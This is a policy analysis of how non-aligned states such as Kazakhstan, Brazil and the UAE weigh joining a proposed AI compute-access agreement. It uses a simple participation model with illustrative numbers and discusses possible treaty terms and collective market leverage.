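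Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Its AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign the Chinese agreement. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that "everyone is hedging". Kazakhstan has cheap electricity and minerals used in AI hardware, and it has signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley". Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025.

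The US State Department has since said that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while substantively supporting initiatives that advance "a competing vision" for AI. It did not say what counts as substantive, or whether Kazakhstan has to choose. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration, though its absence may have had another cause. Other governments are still trying to keep both options open. Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser in Indonesia, said her country should be able to be part of both groups, and Singapore is considering joining the Chinese one. China says it opposes exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Beijing has not publicly asked members of its group to leave Pax Silica, so a state that wants ties with both sides gives up less by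 joining China's group.

### What these states have asked for

India has signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls for fewer "excessive dependencies" and a level playing field for innovation. Its leader was not among the more than twenty who published a call for international control of frontier AI in September, according to Refresher's *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI*. This suggests that India currently cares more about a place in the supply chain than about limits on the leading developers, which would fit its vote for the nuclear fuel bank it hoped to supply. But the declaration is only weak evidence of India's priorities, because ten governments signed it.

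Brazil has been more openly critical of the leading companies. President Lula told the UN General Assembly in September that a handful of them were promoting a race without ethical limits and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he called a failure to regulate them an "unforgivable historical omission". Silva's *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) describes Brazil's membership of the Chinese-led organisation as a hedge. Brazil also wants hardware and has offered minerals in exchange for chips, according to The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026). A compute agreement would therefore interest Brazil most if it limited American companies as well as supplying Brazilian ones.

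The United Arab Emirates has asked for partnership and investment. Its assistant foreign minister for technology, Omran Sharaf, emphasised international partnerships, secure technology and economic growth at the Pax Silica meeting in November, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The Emirates also signed the September call for international control. Because it has its own deal for Nvidia chips, it needs a guarantee from others less than Brazil does.

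Ethiopia's ministry of innovation gave similar reasons for joining the Chinese-led organisation. It wanted to strengthen partnerships and show its commitment to AI, according to *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026). These reasons show an interest in development more than in a share of control, and the ministry did not mention a supply of compute. South Africa and Kenya took a different approach by signing the September call, which includes help for countries that cannot test AI models themselves.

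That document, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, is the closest these governments have come to asking for a joint body. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on 21 September 2026. Its supporters include leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Singapore, Kazakhstan and Türkiye also signed.

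The leaders want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They want governments to adopt common standards, report serious incidents to each other and give every region access to scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he told Politico that he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because of the UN.

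Neither the United States nor China signed. President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that his country totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke against new global governance structures. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, notes that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards are mostly consumers of AI. Few of them make anything that an agency they proposed would control.

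None of these governments has asked for guaranteed compute in exchange for giving up frontier training. Brazil and South Africa want more control over the leaders in AI, Ethiopia wants to develop its AI sector, and the Emirates already has chips. The two-tier bargain comes mostly from researchers in supplier states and their allies, much as suppliers made most of the nuclear proposals. Its supporters would have to persuade customer states that it solves a problem they have.

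### A participation test

Suppose a government joins only if it expects to be better off inside the arrangement:

g × B − c > O

In a simple model, a non-aligned state would join if gB − c > O, where g is the chance that the suppliers will honour the guarantee, B is the value of the access it provides, c is the cost of the restrictions and inspections, and O is the value of the best alternative. If B = 10, c = 2 and O = 5, the condition becomes 10g − 2 > 5, so g must exceed 0.7. A government that put the chance at two in three would stay out. The numbers are only illustrative, and no government would decide by this formula alone, but it shows that joining becomes more attractive if the guarantee is more credible, the access is more valuable, the restrictions are lighter or the alternatives are worse.

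The required chance is (O + c) / B, so better alternatives make a government less likely to accept the guarantee. Suppose a free Chinese model and a Chinese loan raise O from 5 to 7. The government would need to be more than 90% sure that the suppliers would keep the guarantee. If O reached 8, even a perfect guarantee would only match the alternative.

Open-weight models can also lower or raise B, depending on what the guarantee covers. A guarantee of access to an American company's model is worth less when a similar model is free. A guarantee of data-centre time may be worth more, because the user needs somewhere to run the free model. If an open model raises O to 6 but also raises B to 12, the required chance falls from 0.7 to about 0.67. Open models and guaranteed compute are complementary for a customer like Saudi Arabia, which was buying Nvidia's chips when the Saudi company Humain launched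 a platform built on an open Chinese model in September.

By this test, the best-connected states may be the least interested in joining. If the Emirates' own deal with the United States is worth 9, a guarantee with B = 10 and c = 2 can never be the better option. The Emirates might still join to insure against a change of policy in Washington, but it would give up little for that insurance while its chips were arriving. A poor country has fewer alternatives, but it may also get less from the guarantee, because computing time is of limited use without engineers and reliable electricity. With B = 5, c = 1 and O = 2, it would join only if g exceeded 0.6. Adding training and technical help would raise B, so the country could accept a less certain guarantee.

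Export restrictions can make non-aligned states more or less likely to join. The November rule probably made Brazil's alternatives worse, which should make an agreement more attractive. If O fell from 5 to 4, Brazil would need g to exceed only 0.6. But the rule may also have made Brazilian officials trust American promises less. If their estimate of g also fell, from 0.75 to 0.55, Brazil would have joined before the rule but not after it. Restricting exports is therefore not a reliable way for a supplier to push states into an agreement, because it also shows them how easily the supplier can cut them off.

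The test also assumes that a member has to give up its alternative, but Kazakhstan has so far kept both. If a member could still get benefits worth 3 from the other bloc, it would compare 10g − 2 + 3 with 5, and g would only have to exceed 0.4. If the State Department's warning applied to the compute agreement, the threshold would return to 0.7. Letting members also belong to the Chinese-led organisation could therefore do more to attract them than a larger reserve, and would cost almost nothing to set up. American officials would answer that a member of both groups could pass technology to China. That worry is serious for chip shipments, but much less so for computing time in a data centre that inspectors can monitor.

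### Four changes to the terms

Take a government that thinks g is 0.65. With the original numbers, membership is worth 4.5 to it and staying out is worth 5. The table shows how four changes might alter its decision, one at a time:

| Change | Assumed effect | Value of joining | Decision, with O = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | g = 0.65, c = 2 | 4.5 | Stays out |
| Equal rules for all | c falls to 1 | 5.5 | Joins |
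| Seats for users | g rises to 0.75 | 5.5 | Joins |
| Reserve on neutral ground | Covers half of all failures, so g rises to 0.825 | 6.25 | Joins |
| No permanent waiver of rights | c falls to 1.5 | 5.0 | Undecided |

These effect sizes are guesses, so the table cannot be used to rank the changes. But this government is close enough to joining that a fairly small change of any of these kinds could be enough. A reserve, for example, would be enough if it covered just over one failure in seven.

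Equal rules would apply the same compute threshold and inspections to American and Chinese developers as to everyone else. This would remove the part of c that comes from accepting a lower status, which was a central complaint about the nuclear schemes. Suppliers can reply that the risks are not equal. Smugglers have sent chips through Malaysia, and treating it like Norway would either burden Norway unnecessarily or leave the smuggling route open. The body could meet this objection by inspecting any country more often when it found missing chips there, instead of writing a list of suspect countries into the treaty. Getting the US government to accept inspectors at home would be much harder, since it has firmly rejected global control.

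If users had seats, a non-aligned government could help decide whether a supplier had a good reason to cut someone off. That should raise g, provided the voting rules give those seats some power. Suppliers would worry that users would vote for more access while bearing little of the blame for misuse. Suppliers would also have to share intelligence about a suspect company with governments that might warn it. Giving users seats only on the panel that reviews emergency suspensions would reduce both problems.

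Kazakhstan is an obvious place for a neutral reserve, since it already hosts the IAEA's fuel bank and has ties to both blocs. But its neutrality also worries the suppliers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the Diffusion Rule, the chip policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich asked whether it was in America's interest to build huge sovereign AI facilities "out in the middle of the plains of Kazakhstan". A host between Russia and China could come under pressure to seize the chips or let spies in. This is a strong objection to placing 200,000 chips there, but a weak one if a 10,000-chip reserve is divided among five countries, with 2,000 chips in each.

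If members did not have to give up frontier training permanently, they would accept the restrictions for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and keep the right to do their own frontier training afterwards. The nuclear proposals passed only after their sponsors stopped asking customers to give up enrichment. States would find it even harder to give up AI training permanently, because nobody knows what they would be giving up in twenty years. Suppliers would object that a member could use five years of guaranteed compute to train its engineers and then leave as a competitor. They could reduce this risk by guaranteeing data-centre time instead of chips.

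Suppliers may also doubt that they get enough in return. Brazil is not about to train a frontier model, so the United States currently gains little from its promise not to, and would gain more from its help against smuggling. The November rule already makes a country's export controls and cooperation a factor in each licence decision, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Non-aligned states are already providing some of this cooperation without a binding guarantee. They could offer customs records and inspections immediately and ask for a guarantee in return.

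### Market access as leverage

Mid-sized economies could also put pressure on the suppliers. Under the proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, other states would begin with economic measures if the United States refused to join. The most readily available measure is restricting access to their markets. A group of governments could bar AI companies from selling to public bodies, or to anyone in their countries, unless the companies' home government had signed the access guarantee. They could set the same condition for access to electricity, land for data centres, or minerals such as Indonesia's nickel and copper.

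Countries can deter a cut-off by threatening to withdraw business only if enough of them act together. Suppose the United States gains 3 from cutting off a customer and loses 1 in sales, so it goes ahead. If five other countries each withdraw business worth 1 in response, the loss rises to 6, which is more than the gain. In the participation test, this pressure raises g for every member, including those with nothing to withhold.

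The United States can weaken such a group by offering some members a better deal, as it has done with the Emirates. It can also retaliate. According to The Vanguard USA, the November rule says that Commerce could respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or by adding organisations to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. The United States could use similar tools in a dispute over market access. Southeast Asian governments would have a lot to lose. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about £71.5 billion) of investment related to data centres since 2021, and shares in two of the companies that depend on this investment fell by nearly 20% the day after the rule came out.

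A complete ban on American AI would also hurt the countries imposing it, because their companies and hospitals would lose some of the best models. A condition on new government contracts would be easier to keep up, since it wouldn't affect existing users at first. American companies would lose future sales, which would give them a reason to lobby their government for the guarantee. The 21 countries behind the September call would be a natural starting group, since they include Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain as well as Kenya and South Africa. So far they have asked the suppliers to cooperate without saying what they would do if the suppliers refused.
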